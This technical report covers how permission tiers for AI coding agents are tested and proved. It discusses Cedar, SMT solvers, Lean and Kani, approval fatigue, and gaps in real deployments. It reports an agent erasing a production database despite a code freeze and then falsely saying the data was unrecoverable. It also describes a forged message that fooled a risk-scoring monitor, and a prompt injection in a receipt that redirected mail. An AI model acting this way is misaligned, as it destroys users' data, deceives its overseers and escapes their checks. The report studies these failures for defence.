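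Four tests check these limits and related consistency rules on 128 random cases each. Another four, with 64 cases each, check which kinds of evidence the four types of authority accept. The generator first builds a valid conclusion. In the tests of the limits, the code confirms that the validator accepts it, then raises the confidence or tier above its limit and requires the specific error for that violation. This avoids random inputs that are invalid for an unrelated reason.

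The suite also has 11 hand-written tests that change one part of a valid conclusion and check for an error. The developers call these a substitute for mutation testing until they add a tool for it. The tests are useful, but they change the validator's input instead of its code, so unlike mutation testing, they can't show whether the random tests would fail if a check were weakened.

The 64 cases test some outcomes more than others. One type of authority accepts only reports from a program inside the isolated environment, and only five of the generator's 17 rules are for such reports. The generator picks one to three rules per case. If each number of rules is equally likely, about nine of the 64 cases contain only permitted rules, and the other 55 test rejection. According to the suite's comments, each type has 576 cases, but that figure includes the same 512 shared cases for every type.

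The function that maps a combination of rule kinds to a label describing the evidence can be tested without sampling. The six kinds named in the tests make 64 combinations. A short loop could check them all, but the direct tests of the mapping use only eight, chosen by hand.

A more serious limitation is that the generator and the validator look up tier ceilings with the same function. If a programmer raised a ceiling by mistake, the generator would build conclusions at the new ceiling, the validator would accept them, and the random test would still pass. Some hand-written tests reduce this risk by hard-coding the expected value, such as a ceiling of 1 for reports from inside the environment. Testing against a separate table of all the ceilings, written from the specification, would cover the rest.

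## Checking every case with solvers and proof assistants

A million random tests can still miss a rare violation, and rules about file paths and payment amounts apply to far too many requests to check one by one. An SMT solver can cover all of them because it works with the rules' conditions instead of individual requests. It takes a logical formula about numbers, strings and sets, and decides whether any values make the formula true.

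### Tier inclusion as a solver question

To check tier inclusion, a developer asks the solver to find a violation. If tier s is below tier t, the formula describes a request that s allows and t refuses:

allow_s(request) ∧ ¬allow_t(request)

If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no such request exists, which proves the invariant for these two tiers. If it returns "satisfiable", it also provides a counterexample: values that make the formula true.

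Suppose an agent pays invoices, and each request contains the invoice's path and the amount in dollars. In the style of Cedar, the policies for two tiers might be:

```
// cautious tier
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.path like "/invoices/approved/*" && context.amount <= 50 };

// trusting tier
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.path like "/invoices/*" && context.amount <= 100 };
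```

In Cedar, `*` matches any text, including slashes, so each pattern only tests how the path begins. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for these solvers, the question is:

```
(declare-const path String)
(declare-const amount Int)

; the cautious tier allows the request
(assert (and (str.prefixof "/invoices/approved/" path)
             (<= amount 50)))

; the trusting tier refuses it
(assert (not (and (str.prefixof "/invoices/" path)
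                  (<= amount 100))))

(check-sat)
```

The solver returns "unsatisfiable". Any path that begins with `/invoices/approved/` also begins with `/invoices/`, and any amount up to 50 is also below 100, so the two assertions contradict each other. The result holds for paths of any length.

Now suppose someone adds a policy to the trusting tier to protect payroll:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
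when { context.path like "*/payroll/*" && context.amount > 20 };
```

The trusting tier now refuses a request if the permit policy doesn't match or the forbid policy does. The second assertion becomes:

```
(assert (not (and (str.prefixof "/invoices/" path)
                  (<= amount 100)
                  (not (and (str.contains path "/payroll/")
                            (> amount 20))))))
```

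This makes the formula satisfiable. One solution is the path `/invoices/approved/payroll/` with an amount of 21, which the cautious tier allows and the trusting tier denies. A random test would almost never produce such a request unless its generator built paths from the policies. Adding the same forbid policy to the cautious tier makes the formula unsatisfiable again.

Cedar returns only allow or deny. For a system that can also ask, the developer needs two questions for each pair of tiers:

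- Does the lower tier ever ask or allow when the higher tier denies?
- Does the lower tier ever allow when the higher tier asks or denies?

Every violation of tier inclusion is an answer to at least one of these questions. A chain of five tiers has four neighboring pairs, so checking it takes eight questions.

### Comparing policy sets with Cedar Analysis

Cedar Analysis, an open-source toolkit from 2025, writes these formulas automatically. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes the toolkit's two parts. The Cedar Symbolic Compiler translates policies into formulas for a solver such as CVC5, and a command-line tool uses the formulas to compare two policy sets or look for mistakes in one.

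The comparison puts the first policy set into one of four categories. The last column below applies them to tier inclusion.

| First set allows something the second refuses | Second set allows something the first refuses | Category of the first set | Tier inclusion, if the first set is the lower tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | equivalent | holds |
| no | yes | less permissive | holds |
| yes | no | more permissive | fails |
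| yes | yes | incomparable | fails |

The tool gives a separate result for each combination of requester type, action and resource type. A developer can compare each tier with the next one up and reject a change if any result is "more permissive" or "incomparable".

AWS demonstrates the tool on a photo-sharing application. The original policy lets users view and comment on their own photos and public PNG or JPEG files. To make it easier to read, a developer splits it into a permit policy for owners, another for image files, and a forbid policy for private files. The tool reports that the new set is less permissive, because the forbid policy also stops owners from seeing their own private photos. Moving the privacy condition into the permit policy for image files makes the new set equivalent to the original.

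A lower tier can also pass the comparison because of a mistake. If its only permit policy requires an amount that is both below 10 and above 50, the tier denies everything, so tier inclusion holds. The toolkit checks for such impossible conditions and for policy sets that deny every request of some type.

The compiler comes with machine-checked proofs that the analysis is sound (when it confirms a property, the property holds for every possible request) and complete (when it reports a violation, a real violation exists). Either guarantee is weak alone, since an analysis that always reported a violation would be sound and one that never did would be complete. The scope comparison in Niyikiza's delegation tokens is designed only to be sound, which is why it rejects some child tokens that are narrower than their parents.

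### How a translation into formulas goes wrong

A solver's answer is about the formula, so a mistake in the translation can produce a false proof. This constructed example has two policies:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.amount + context.fee > 100 };
```

Cedar stores whole numbers in 64 bits, and a sum that doesn't fit causes an error. A policy applies only if its condition is true, so a forbid policy whose condition causes an error has no effect. For example, if a forbid policy limits the sum of a payment and its fee, Cedar still allows an agent's request for a payment of 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 with a fee of 1.

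A translation that used mathematical integers would treat the sum as greater than 100, so the solver would wrongly verify that no total above 100 gets through. Writing the limit as a permit policy for totals up to 100 is safer, because an error then leads to a denial. Hidden attributes likewise weaken forbid policies but not permit policies.

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes a framework for building policy analyses that are provably free of such mistakes. Its symbolic compiler translates each Cedar expression into either a value or a marker for an error, so errors are part of the formula. Formula simplification, together with error handling, caused subtle bugs during development, which the proofs caught.

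A Cedar application has finitely many users, files and groups, but the solver's formulas describe infinitely many. Groups can contain other groups, but no group may contain itself, even indirectly. Stating this rule for all possible groups requires a "for every" formula, which can make solvers time out or return "unknown". SymCert therefore states the rule only for the entities that the policies can reach, called the footprint.

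As a result, the solver can return impossible data about everything else. In Torlak's example, a policy lets users of a learning platform take introductory computer science courses, and the analysis checks whether the policy denies all requests. The solver finds a course, "Lean 101", that a user may take, but its answer also includes a category called "All" that contains itself. SymCert repairs the answer by keeping the solver's values for the footprint and removing all other entities from every group. It then extracts a finite set of data that Cedar can evaluate. Without this repair, nobody could prove completeness, because a reported violation might depend on data that can't exist.

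### What SymCert proves and what it cost

Torlak wrote SymCert in Lean, a proof assistant, where people or software write a proof as code and a small program checks every step. The central theorem is that the formula for an expression always gives the same result as Cedar's own evaluation. A first attempt to prove this directly, in a different language, covered only part of Cedar, took about 8,000 lines, and was hard to maintain.

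The Lean proof divides the theorem into two properties:

- Reducibility: if all the inputs are known, the compiler's output is the result that Cedar would give.
- Interpretability: compiling an expression and then filling in the solver's values gives the same result as filling in the values first and then compiling.

Filling in the values first leaves no unknowns, so reducibility applies, and the central theorem follows in four lines of code.

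Torlak built five analyses with the framework. One of them, `verifyImplies`, checks whether a second policy set allows everything the first allows, which is tier inclusion for Cedar. The proofs show that all five are sound and complete, as long as the solver is correct.

| | Lines of code | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| SymCert's components | 2,239 | 158 |
| proofs about the components | 21,747 | 505 |
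| the five analyses | 39 | less than 1 |
| proofs about the five analyses | 512 | 7 |

Most of the work therefore goes into the framework, and each new analysis takes little effort. Changes to Cedar add work. Supporting dates and durations took a developer who was new to Lean eight days, and supporting tags took four.

The checks are fast. A demonstration tool ran about 1,500 queries on eight example applications. The median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve, and no application took more than seven seconds in total. In three of the eight applications, the tool found policies that were redundant or had no effect. These applications have only two to 15 policies each, so the timings don't show how the method performs on a large company's rules.

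Zelkova, AWS's older analyzer, analyzes the policies that control access to AWS's cloud services and runs about a billion times a day. According to Torlak, its encoding is sound but not complete, so it can raise false alarms. Cedar's designers made completeness possible by choosing language features that fit what solvers can decide.

### Checking code, models and sequences of steps

SymCert analyzes policies written in one language, but many agents' permission rules are ordinary program code, and some invariants concern whole sessions. Other methods cover these cases, though each has limits and drawbacks.

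| Method | What it covers | Main limit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solver on policies | every request of the declared types | looks at single decisions | a correct translation into formulas |
| bounded model checker on code | every input up to a fixed size | loops and data with no size limit | computing time |
| proof assistant | inputs of any size | anything missing from the definitions | people's time |
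| model checker on a transition model | every sequence of steps in the model | the number of states | building the model |

### Bounded model checking with Kani

Kani checks Rust code directly. A developer writes a short function called a proof harness, and, as *Kani* describes, the tool translates it for CBMC, an engine that checks all its possible inputs down to individual bits. In pseudocode, a harness for tier inclusion looks almost the same as a property-based test:

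```
harness tier_inclusion:
    s, t = any two settings
    assume s <= t
    for each operation a:
        assert decision(s, a) <= decision(t, a)
```

A random test may have to discard most of its pairs because they aren't ordered. Kani adds s ≤ t to the formula as a constraint, so the solver considers only ordered pairs. The developer doesn't need to design a generator or worry about missing rare inputs.

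Kani's checks are bounded, meaning that they follow each loop only up to a fixed number of rounds. They can still cover all of portcullis's core settings, which have a fixed number of operations with three levels each, and Nucleus describes its checks as complete over this finite set. File paths and commands have no maximum length, so a bounded check covers only the shorter ones. The Kani checks also exclude operations that developers add to the core ones, because portcullis stores them in a data structure whose memory use is too complicated for this method.

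A project can verify many harnesses and still prove little about whether its functions are correct. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* reports that Kani verified 11,970 of 16,748 automatically generated harnesses. Those checks rule out certain classes of undefined behavior, such as invalid memory access, but don't show that a function returns the right answer. Even counting harnesses written by hand, the project verified only 989 functions against a formal description of what they should do.

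### Nucleus's move from Verus to Kani and Lean

Nucleus has changed its verification tools, so its proof counts should be given with dates. In March 2026 it relied mainly on Verus, which uses an SMT solver to check claims that developers write alongside their Rust code. By June it had dropped Verus, and its documentation contained two different counts of Kani proofs.

| Documentation | Verus | Kani | Lean |
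|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, March 2026 | 297 proofs | checks of the surrounding runtime, no count | planned |
| Nucleus, June 2026, project overview | removed | 113 harnesses | about 277 theorems |
| Nucleus, June 2026, verified claims | not used | 159 harnesses | 28 theorems in its summary table |

The June overview says only that Verus "was evaluated and removed", which understates its earlier role. In March, the project's automated checks required at least 297 Verus proofs. The two June counts for Kani aren't individually dated, so the difference between them may reflect growth or a different way of counting.

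Nucleus also requires that its number of proofs never fall. This stops developers from quietly deleting a proof that has become inconvenient, but they can still replace a proof of an important property with a proof of a trivial one. The rule also needs a new starting count when the tools change.

The documentation is also inconsistent about when the Kani checks run. Nucleus's formal methods plan puts them in a nightly job and lists using them to block changes as future work. A checklist in the June documentation describes a full run each night and a count of the harnesses for each proposed change. But according to Nucleus's list of verified claims, a failing harness blocks the change. If the checklist is right, a developer could merge a change that breaks a proof and learn about it the next day.

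### What a proof assistant adds

A proof assistant can cover cases that no program could list. One of Nucleus's Lean proofs shows that the three capability levels form a Heyting algebra. This is a lattice in which, for any settings b and c, there is a largest setting x whose meet with b is at or below c. For permissions, x is the loosest restriction that keeps profile b within limit c. If b sets pushing to Always and c limits it to LowRisk, x sets it to LowRisk. If b is already within the limit, x is Always, since b needs no restriction.

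The defining property involves three levels, each with three possible values, so Lean can check all 27 cases for one operation. With 12 operations, there would be 27¹², or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷, cases. A general theorem avoids checking them individually. Because portcullis computes the meet separately for each operation, the property extends from one operation to any number, including a thirteenth added later.

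Lean's automation can also fail on something that an ordinary test shows easily. One example is the collision in Nucleus between the branch names `a/b` and `a-b`. Aeneas translates the conversion code from Rust into Lean, but Lean's automation couldn't evaluate the translated loop. The developers therefore proved in Lean that a single step of the loop treats `/` and `-` alike, and used tests on the Rust code to show the full collision. They disclose this gap instead of covering it with `sorry`, a placeholder that lets Lean accept an unfinished proof. The project's automated checks reject any use of `sorry`.

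### Sessions as transition models

Rules about the order of events need a model with states and steps. *Security Property Verification by Transition Model* (Hu, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains how to build one for an access control policy. A simple rule has two states, grant and deny. A workflow needs more, because its second step becomes available only after the first. A model checker such as NuSMV then explores every sequence of steps and, if one leads to a violation, returns it.

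Developers state the requirements in temporal logic. In one common version, AG means "in every state the system can reach", and AX means "in every possible next state". Take the session invariant that authority may rise only through a named grant. For each action a, let open_a mean that the agent may take a without asking, and grant_a that a person is now granting it:

AG((¬open_a ∧ ¬grant_a) ⟹ AX ¬open_a)

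In words, if an action isn't open and nobody is granting it, it won't be open in the next state. Tier inclusion requires comparing two runs. These formulas can't do that directly, so the developer has to run both tiers side by side in one model.

Hu distinguishes safety properties (something bad never happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens). Read literally, the report's pseudocode for limiting simultaneous access violates safety, because it lets a process in unless the current count is greater than the limit. With a limit of one and one process already inside, the count equals the limit, so a second process gets in too. A model checker would find this violation in a few steps.

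Changing "greater than" to "at least" fixes the safety problem but exposes a liveness problem. The pseudocode adds one to the count at every step a process spends trying to enter, so a waiting process keeps raising the count and never gets in. These observations about the pseudocode are original to this report. Shared budgets for several agents could easily contain the same two mistakes.

The main limit is the number of states, since combining n policies with two states each can give 2ⁿ states, or about a billion for 30 policies. Hu also describes tools that work without transitions. Margrave, for example, can compute all the situations in which two policies give different results, whereas an SMT solver returns one counterexample at a time.

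### Properties for systems of several agents

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) also uses temporal logic. It models a host agent that divides a user's request into sub-tasks and assigns them to other agents and tools. It defines 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the life cycle of a sub-task. For example, the host may call only validated agents and tools, and a canceled sub-task must stay canceled.

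None of the 30 properties compares one agent's permissions with another's. Allegrini and colleagues describe a confused deputy attack, in which an innocent-sounding task reaches an agent that can use a sensitive tool. If both agents have passed validation, this attack violates none of the properties. Ruling out the attack would require modeling each agent's authority and adding a property such as attenuation. The model also has no state for a sub-task that is waiting for a person's approval, so it can't represent the decision to ask for approval.

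Allegrini and colleagues specify the properties but report no run of a model checker. They assume that the validation works correctly and leave deriving models from real code to future work. A run might reveal conflicts between the properties. Under one property, every sub-task being dispatched eventually starts work. But if a user can cancel a sub-task during dispatch, it will never start, because canceled sub-tasks stay canceled.

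### Questions that no program can always answer

All of these methods need either a limited set of cases or a proof that somebody writes. An agent platform may also have rules for changing permissions, such as one that lets a file's owner give other agents access. Its users may want to know whether any sequence of such changes could give a particular agent the right to push code.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no program can answer this question correctly for every system. In their model, a table lists the rights that each subject (a user or program) has over each object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command tests for certain rights and, if it finds them, adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example:

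```
command share(owner, other, file):
    if owner has "own" over file
    then give other "read" over file
```

The proof shows that such commands can imitate any computer program. Subjects stand for the program's memory cells, and their rights record what each cell contains. The commands add one particular right only if the program stops. Since no method can decide for every program whether it will stop, no method can decide for every permission system whether a right will ever leak. A developer may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe.

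Harrison and Ruzzo (1978) studied a restricted version in *Monotonic Protection Systems*. They call a system monotonic if its commands never remove rights or destroy subjects or objects. Rights can then only accumulate, which is the opposite of a session in which authority can only stay the same or fall. Tier inclusion is different from both because it compares two settings and doesn't involve time. A system that is monotonic in the 1978 sense can therefore break every invariant about sessions.

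Even with this restriction, the question remains undecidable if each command tests for at most two rights, but it becomes decidable if each tests for at most one. The difficulty comes from creating new subjects without limit. If the number of subjects and objects is fixed, the table has finitely many possible contents, so a program could in principle check them all.

Attenuation makes it easy to determine which agents a right can reach, even when agents can create new agents without limit. If an agent can pass on authority only by giving a child part of its own, a right can reach only the agents that start with it and their descendants. A developer can prove this by induction, without exploring sequences of commands.

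Cedar avoids the problem by analyzing one decision at a time and restricting what a policy can contain. Its conditions have no loops and translate into formulas about strings, fixed-size numbers, finite sets and records that a solver can always decide. A policy written as an arbitrary script, such as a hook in Claude Code, has no such guarantee, because no program can compare every possible pair of scripts.

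Cedar's analyses, however, don't cover how the data changes. `verifyImplies` considers every valid set of users and groups, so tier inclusion still holds after someone edits a group. But the analysis can't show whether an agent could add itself to a group to which the policies grant permissions. If separate rules let agents edit that data, the developer again faces Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's question and has to restrict those rules as well.

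## From a checked model to a running agent

The tests and proofs so far are about the decision function. Users care about what happens to their files, accounts and money, and a correct decision function protects those only if the software around it behaves as the model assumes. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, set out the main assumptions in a short theorem. Their grants list effects instead of tools, where an effect is a consequence such as disclosing a particular file to a particular person. Each call c comes with a description κ(c) of the effects it could have, and the system permits the call only if all of them are in the granted set C. Every effect that occurs is then in C, provided that:

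- the call's real effects are all in κ(c)
- every effect passes through a component that makes this check

The proof is one line: real effects of c ⊆ κ(c) ⊆ C. Neither assumption is about the permission lattice, so no proof about the lattice can establish either one. Systems that ask people for approval need a third assumption, that people read what they approve.

### Actions that skip the check

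Nucleus publishes a list of known gaps alongside its proofs. In the two components that connect it to Claude Code, 146 places in the code open files, start programs or make web requests without going through the layer that enforces the policy. These actions still get a permission decision first, including a check for required approvals. But the code's structure doesn't force this, so a bug at any of these places could let an action through unchecked.

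A second gap is the `effects()` function. It gives developers access to a layer that checks capability levels but skips approval obligations and doesn't update the session's record of what the agent has read. For an operation that needs approval, this turns "ask" into "allow". As worded, this description of `effects()` conflicts with Nucleus's claim that nobody can act through the same runtime without passing the approval check. The test behind that claim shows that outside code can't forge the token that proves the check has passed, but not that every function requires the token.

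Tier inclusion can't detect either problem. When several routes lead to the same action, the agent effectively gets the most permissive decision among them. A route with no check allows the action in every tier, so all the tiers become equal and the invariant holds. A developer has to search the code for direct calls to find such routes, and can close them by running the agent in a sandbox that blocks everything except the checked layer.

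The services that agents call have the same weakness. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live servers that offer tools to agents over the internet. About 41% required no authentication, so strict permissions for one agent don't stop anyone else from calling them. The researchers also tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth, and all of them had at least one authentication flaw.

### Permissions that contain other permissions

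An agent that can run any shell command can usually also read files, download pages and send data, regardless of its settings for those operations. portcullis counts the shell only as a way to send data, and its README describes the `local-dev` profile as "write + shell without web". That description is accurate only if something else blocks the shell's internet access.

`codegen` has the same levels and relies on its virtual machine to keep the shell offline. But the Nucleus quickstart demonstrates `codegen` on the user's own computer without the virtual machine, where shell commands still run without approval, under a heading that calls the profile network-isolated. portcullis can also block individual programs, but this keeps the shell offline only if the blocklist includes every program that can reach the network. The README does say that the library doesn't prevent attacks within a single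 capability, and an unrestricted shell is a single capability that can supply all three parts of the dangerous combination.

Broad shell permissions are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. It puts rules that allow any command at 5% and rules that allow a whole programming language, such as Python, at another 43%, and calls the second kind "essentially equivalent in practice" to the first. Claude Code suspends such rules in auto mode, but according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, any list of them "will inevitably be incomplete".

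### Computing effective authority

Effective authority is everything an agent can bring about with its permissions, including indirectly. A developer can estimate it by closing a setting under a list of implications, where a → b means that an agent with permission a can also bring about b:

1. Write down the implications that hold where the agent runs.
2. Wherever a → b and b has a lower level than a, raise b to a's level.
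3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

With 12 operations and three levels, this takes at most 24 increases. Write cl(c) for the result. Closing a setting never lowers a level, and closing it twice changes nothing more. It is also monotone:

c ≤ c′ ⟹ cl(c) ≤ cl(c′)

So if the same implications hold for two tiers, closing them can't reverse their order, but it can make them equal.

This example is an original calculation from the nine operations that the Nucleus guide lists for its profiles. Suppose an agent runs on an ordinary laptop with internet access and a saved login for the code repository. Shell access then lets it perform every file operation, fetch pages, commit, push and open pull requests, and fetching pages lets it search the web. The `local-dev` profile sets the shell to LowRisk and sets searching, fetching, pushing and opening pull requests to Never. Closing the profile under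 these implications raises all four to LowRisk, which gives exactly the levels of `fix-issue`, the full development profile. The two profiles therefore give this agent the same capabilities, even though `local-dev` is strictly lower as written.

To rerun tier inclusion, the developer also needs effective decisions. An agent can choose its route, so its effective decision about an effect e is the most permissive one available:

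d\*(t, e) = the highest d(t, a) among the actions a that can bring about e

| Effect | `local-dev`, listed | `fix-issue`, listed | `local-dev`, effective | `fix-issue`, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| run shell commands | allow | ask | allow | ask |
| fetch pages | deny | allow | allow | allow |
| push code | deny | ask | allow | ask |
| open a pull request | deny | ask | allow | ask |

The listed decisions violate tier inclusion only for shell commands, and the combination rule seemed to justify that because the lower tier had no web access. The effective decisions violate tier inclusion in three rows. The justification no longer applies, because the lower tier looks local but can push code without asking, while the higher tier has to ask.

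One repair is to apply the combination rule to cl(c) instead of c. `local-dev` then has all three capability groups, so it asks before shell commands, and every route to fetching or pushing goes through that prompt. This removes all the violations, but the user has to approve every shell command. The other repair is to make the implications false. In a virtual machine without network access, the shell implies only file operations and commits, so taking the closure of `local-dev` changes nothing and its listed decisions are accurate.

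Closing can also make incomparable profiles comparable. `database-client` turns on only the shell, which it needs to run database programs. If nothing restricts the shell to those programs, the profile's closed setting lies above `web-research`, which turns on three operations. The list of implications has to be accurate, because a missing implication hides authority and one that doesn't hold in practice produces false alarms.

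### Two sources with one name

A decision function d takes names and labels as input, not the things they refer to. If m maps each source to an identifier and m(x) = m(y), then d(m(x), a) = d(m(y), a) for every action a. Every invariant stated over identifiers can therefore hold even when x and y get the same permissions but should have different ones.

The branch names `a/b` and `a-b`, which Nucleus turns into one identifier, are an example of this. The project checks all 256 possible byte values to prove that the conversion accepts exactly the permitted characters, but this theorem doesn't cover uniqueness. The conversion replaces each forbidden character with a dash, which makes the theorem true but also causes the collision. The collision doesn't affect the project's own access decisions, but it would matter if another service used the identifier alone to tell two branches apart.

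Agents also misidentify things on their own. In a case adapted from an internal incident log, Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to someone else. The agent's mistake was to assume that a similar name meant the right owner, so a rule that allows deleting jobs would permit the deletion. To prevent this, the rule would have to compare the job's recorded owner with the user.

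Wrong labels on data cause the same problem. One gap on the Nucleus list is that its file-reading function returns data without a label, so the compiler's checks on labeled data don't apply and only the runtime's own tracking is left.

### Approvals that do not review

The figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's prompts comes from one sentence in Anthropic's engineering article on auto mode, which gives no sample size or period. By August 2026, Anthropic put the rate at 97%. Neither number proves that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless.

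A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

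If each decision is scored by the share of dangerous requests that get through, deny scores 0% and allow scores 100%. In this experiment, ask scored about 86%, rising to 95% late in a session. The order deny < ask < allow still holds, but ask is much closer to allow than to deny. A cautious tier that provably asks where a trusting tier allows may therefore be only slightly safer.

The formulas also leave out how prompts affect each other. Adding an ask rule for a harmless command never loosens any single decision. But the figures suggest that a user is less likely to catch a dangerous prompt after 50 harmless ones. Each new ask rule can therefore weaken the others even when the rule set satisfies the invariant about ask rules.

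The experiment is also relevant to Claude Code, where an ask rule for pushes replaces the classifier's review with a prompt. People did far worse than the classifier in this test, although a prompt seems stricter because a person decides. Many users remove the prompt altogether, and according to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in `bypassPermissions` mode.

The results warrant caution because the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose, and because Anthropic published the results to support making auto mode the default. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic concedes that for someone who reviews every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

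Users do look harder at some requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, but the difference is large enough to suggest asking users fewer, bigger questions.

### Effects that no tool call describes

Permission rules apply to the calls an agent makes through its tools. Suppose an agent helps a university write a program that publishes grades, and the program then runs unattended every night. According to the lecture slides in UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, the program's request to the grading system "is not a tool call", so no permission rule applies. The operating system can restrict the program's network access, but it can't check whether the grades are correct. The program may also publish grades long after the session in which the agent wrote the code, so an invariant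 about the agent's authority during that session doesn't cover what the program does.

Even when there is a tool call, its text may not reveal its effect. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit erased SaaStr's production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The user had repeatedly told it to freeze the code. The command ran an ordinary project script whose name didn't show that it would reach the production database. The agent then falsely said that the data couldn't be restored.

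UT Austin traces the loss to several missing controls. The freeze existed only as an instruction to the model, and the same credential opened both the development and production databases. A permission rule for the command would have had to check which database the credential opened. A separate credential for development would have made that check unnecessary.

The lecture recommends building approval into programs that act on their own. The program first prepares an exact description of the effect, including the targets, values and recipients. A person approves a digital fingerprint of that description. Before acting, the program checks that the description and the conditions it depends on haven't changed, and afterwards it records what happened. In the example, an approval works once and expires after 15 minutes.

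The required control depends on the effect's consequences. Reading is automatic, a draft that others can see triggers a notification, an email or a grade needs exact approval, and deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure. This rule is monotone over effects, and in practice it reserves approvals for the few actions where they matter.

### Does narrower scoping work?

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested whether a system can give an agent only the permissions its current task needs. The system grants a permission only if it falls within a fixed ceiling for the user's department, a small language model predicts from the task description that the task needs it, and the rules prohibiting certain combinations allow it.

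The data consists of 600 tasks at an invented company with six departments and 15 types of permission. Each permission counts for one, two or three points according to its risk, 31 points in all. On the 100 tasks held out for testing, Noyan measured how many of those points each layer removed:

| Layers in use | Risk points removed |
|---|---|
| department ceiling | 27.9% |
| task model | 84.2% |
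| ceiling and task model | 84.4% |
| all three | 84.4% |

The percentages overstate the design's benefit because they also count withheld permissions that the task needed. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. With the ceiling and the task model combined, 23% of tasks lacked at least one necessary permission. The 0.2 points that the ceiling added came entirely from two tasks that lost permissions they needed. No configuration met both conditions that Noyan had set in advance, which were that fewer than 10% of tasks lack a necessary permission and that precision be at least 0.90.

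The amount of unneeded authority is more informative. The task model granted an average of about 4.9 points per task, of which only 0.53 were unnecessary. This is an improvement on giving each department a fixed set of permissions.

The prohibition rules had no effect when applied after the task model, because the model never granted a forbidden combination. When Noyan removed the model, the rules cut the risk points of three departments' ceilings by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. In the security department they blocked 20 of 90 tasks, because the ceiling included both reading the database and making web requests, and the rule removed the permission to make web requests. Nineteen of those tasks didn't need the database, so they would have succeeded if the department had held fewer permissions. These 19 tasks were blocked because combination rules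 break monotonicity. Noyan suggests triggering the rules only when an agent uses both permissions, but hasn't tested this.

All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the results don't show how the design performs under attack. The task model reads a description that an attacker may be able to influence, and Noyan expects the model to grant too much if the description is malicious. The scores count listed permissions, not effective authority.

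### Checking calls and judging effects

Wei and Xiong argue that permissions are the wrong thing to measure because they describe interfaces, while people care about consequences. In their example, a user wants a summary sent to a manager, Alice. By the time the request reaches the mail service, the restriction may have been reduced to "may send mail", and then to a check that the agent's token is valid. These checks don't enforce the original limit.

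In the model, the grant permits disclosing the summary to Alice. If a hidden instruction in a receipt leads the agent to send it to Bob as well, the description of the new call includes disclosure to Bob. The grant doesn't permit that, so the system refuses the call, whether or not it recognizes the instruction as an attack.

The descriptions are hard to obtain. Wei and Xiong want each service's operator to sign a description for each version and would deny any call without one. If an operator can describe an operation only in general terms, the system may refuse harmless calls. For example, an unrestricted shell command could do almost anything, so an accurate description of it would rarely fit within a narrow grant. If a description leaves out a real effect, the guarantee fails silently. Wei and Xiong haven't measured a deployed system, so it's unknown how serious these problems would be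 in practice.

The argument for deterministic checks at the tool boundary is that they give the same answer however someone has manipulated the agent, whereas a model that judges risk can be manipulated too. Zabolotnii cites an experiment at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which a language model scored each tool call from 0 to 10 and the system held any call that scored at least 3. A forged user message in the text lowered one harmful action's average score from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the action scored below 3, so the system did not hold it. Zabolotnii calls fixed rules on tool calls "a genuine guarantee at the boundary" and would never let a model's judgment authorize an action.

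But the same paper argues that individually permitted calls can still lead to harm. For example, an agent might prepare a medication order from an outdated list of the patient's drugs. The agent is allowed to read the list and submit the order, so every call passes. The order is dangerous because the list is out of date, and a rule about tool names and arguments doesn't check for that.

Zabolotnii's experiments support part of this. A check of permissions and format admitted 62 of 87 faults constructed in a coding agent's changes. This baseline was deliberately weak, since it looked only at the path the agent declared and not at the file's contents. On 18 hand-written sequences, a check of the current state alone gave the right answer for 12. The full policy, which also tracks whether earlier evidence and approvals are still valid, was right on all 18. Zabolotnii wrote both the policy and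 the expected answers, so this shows that history can matter but not how often it does.

Richer checks also miss faults. When another company's AI model wrote new test cases without seeing Zabolotnii's system, the system let through 35 of 79 faults. After a review excluded cases outside the system's stated scope, the system had still missed 16 of 62, mostly because no detector looked for that kind of fault, so a better rule for combining the detectors wouldn't have helped.

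The two positions are compatible because a developer can use both checks and take the meet of their decisions, which is the more restrictive one. A check on context or effects can then turn allow into ask or deny, but can never loosen the boundary's decision. Any proof about the maximum authority at the boundary therefore still holds, even if an attacker manipulates the second check. If the second check mostly returns ask, though, it adds to the prompts that users already approve without reading, so it should return deny where it can.
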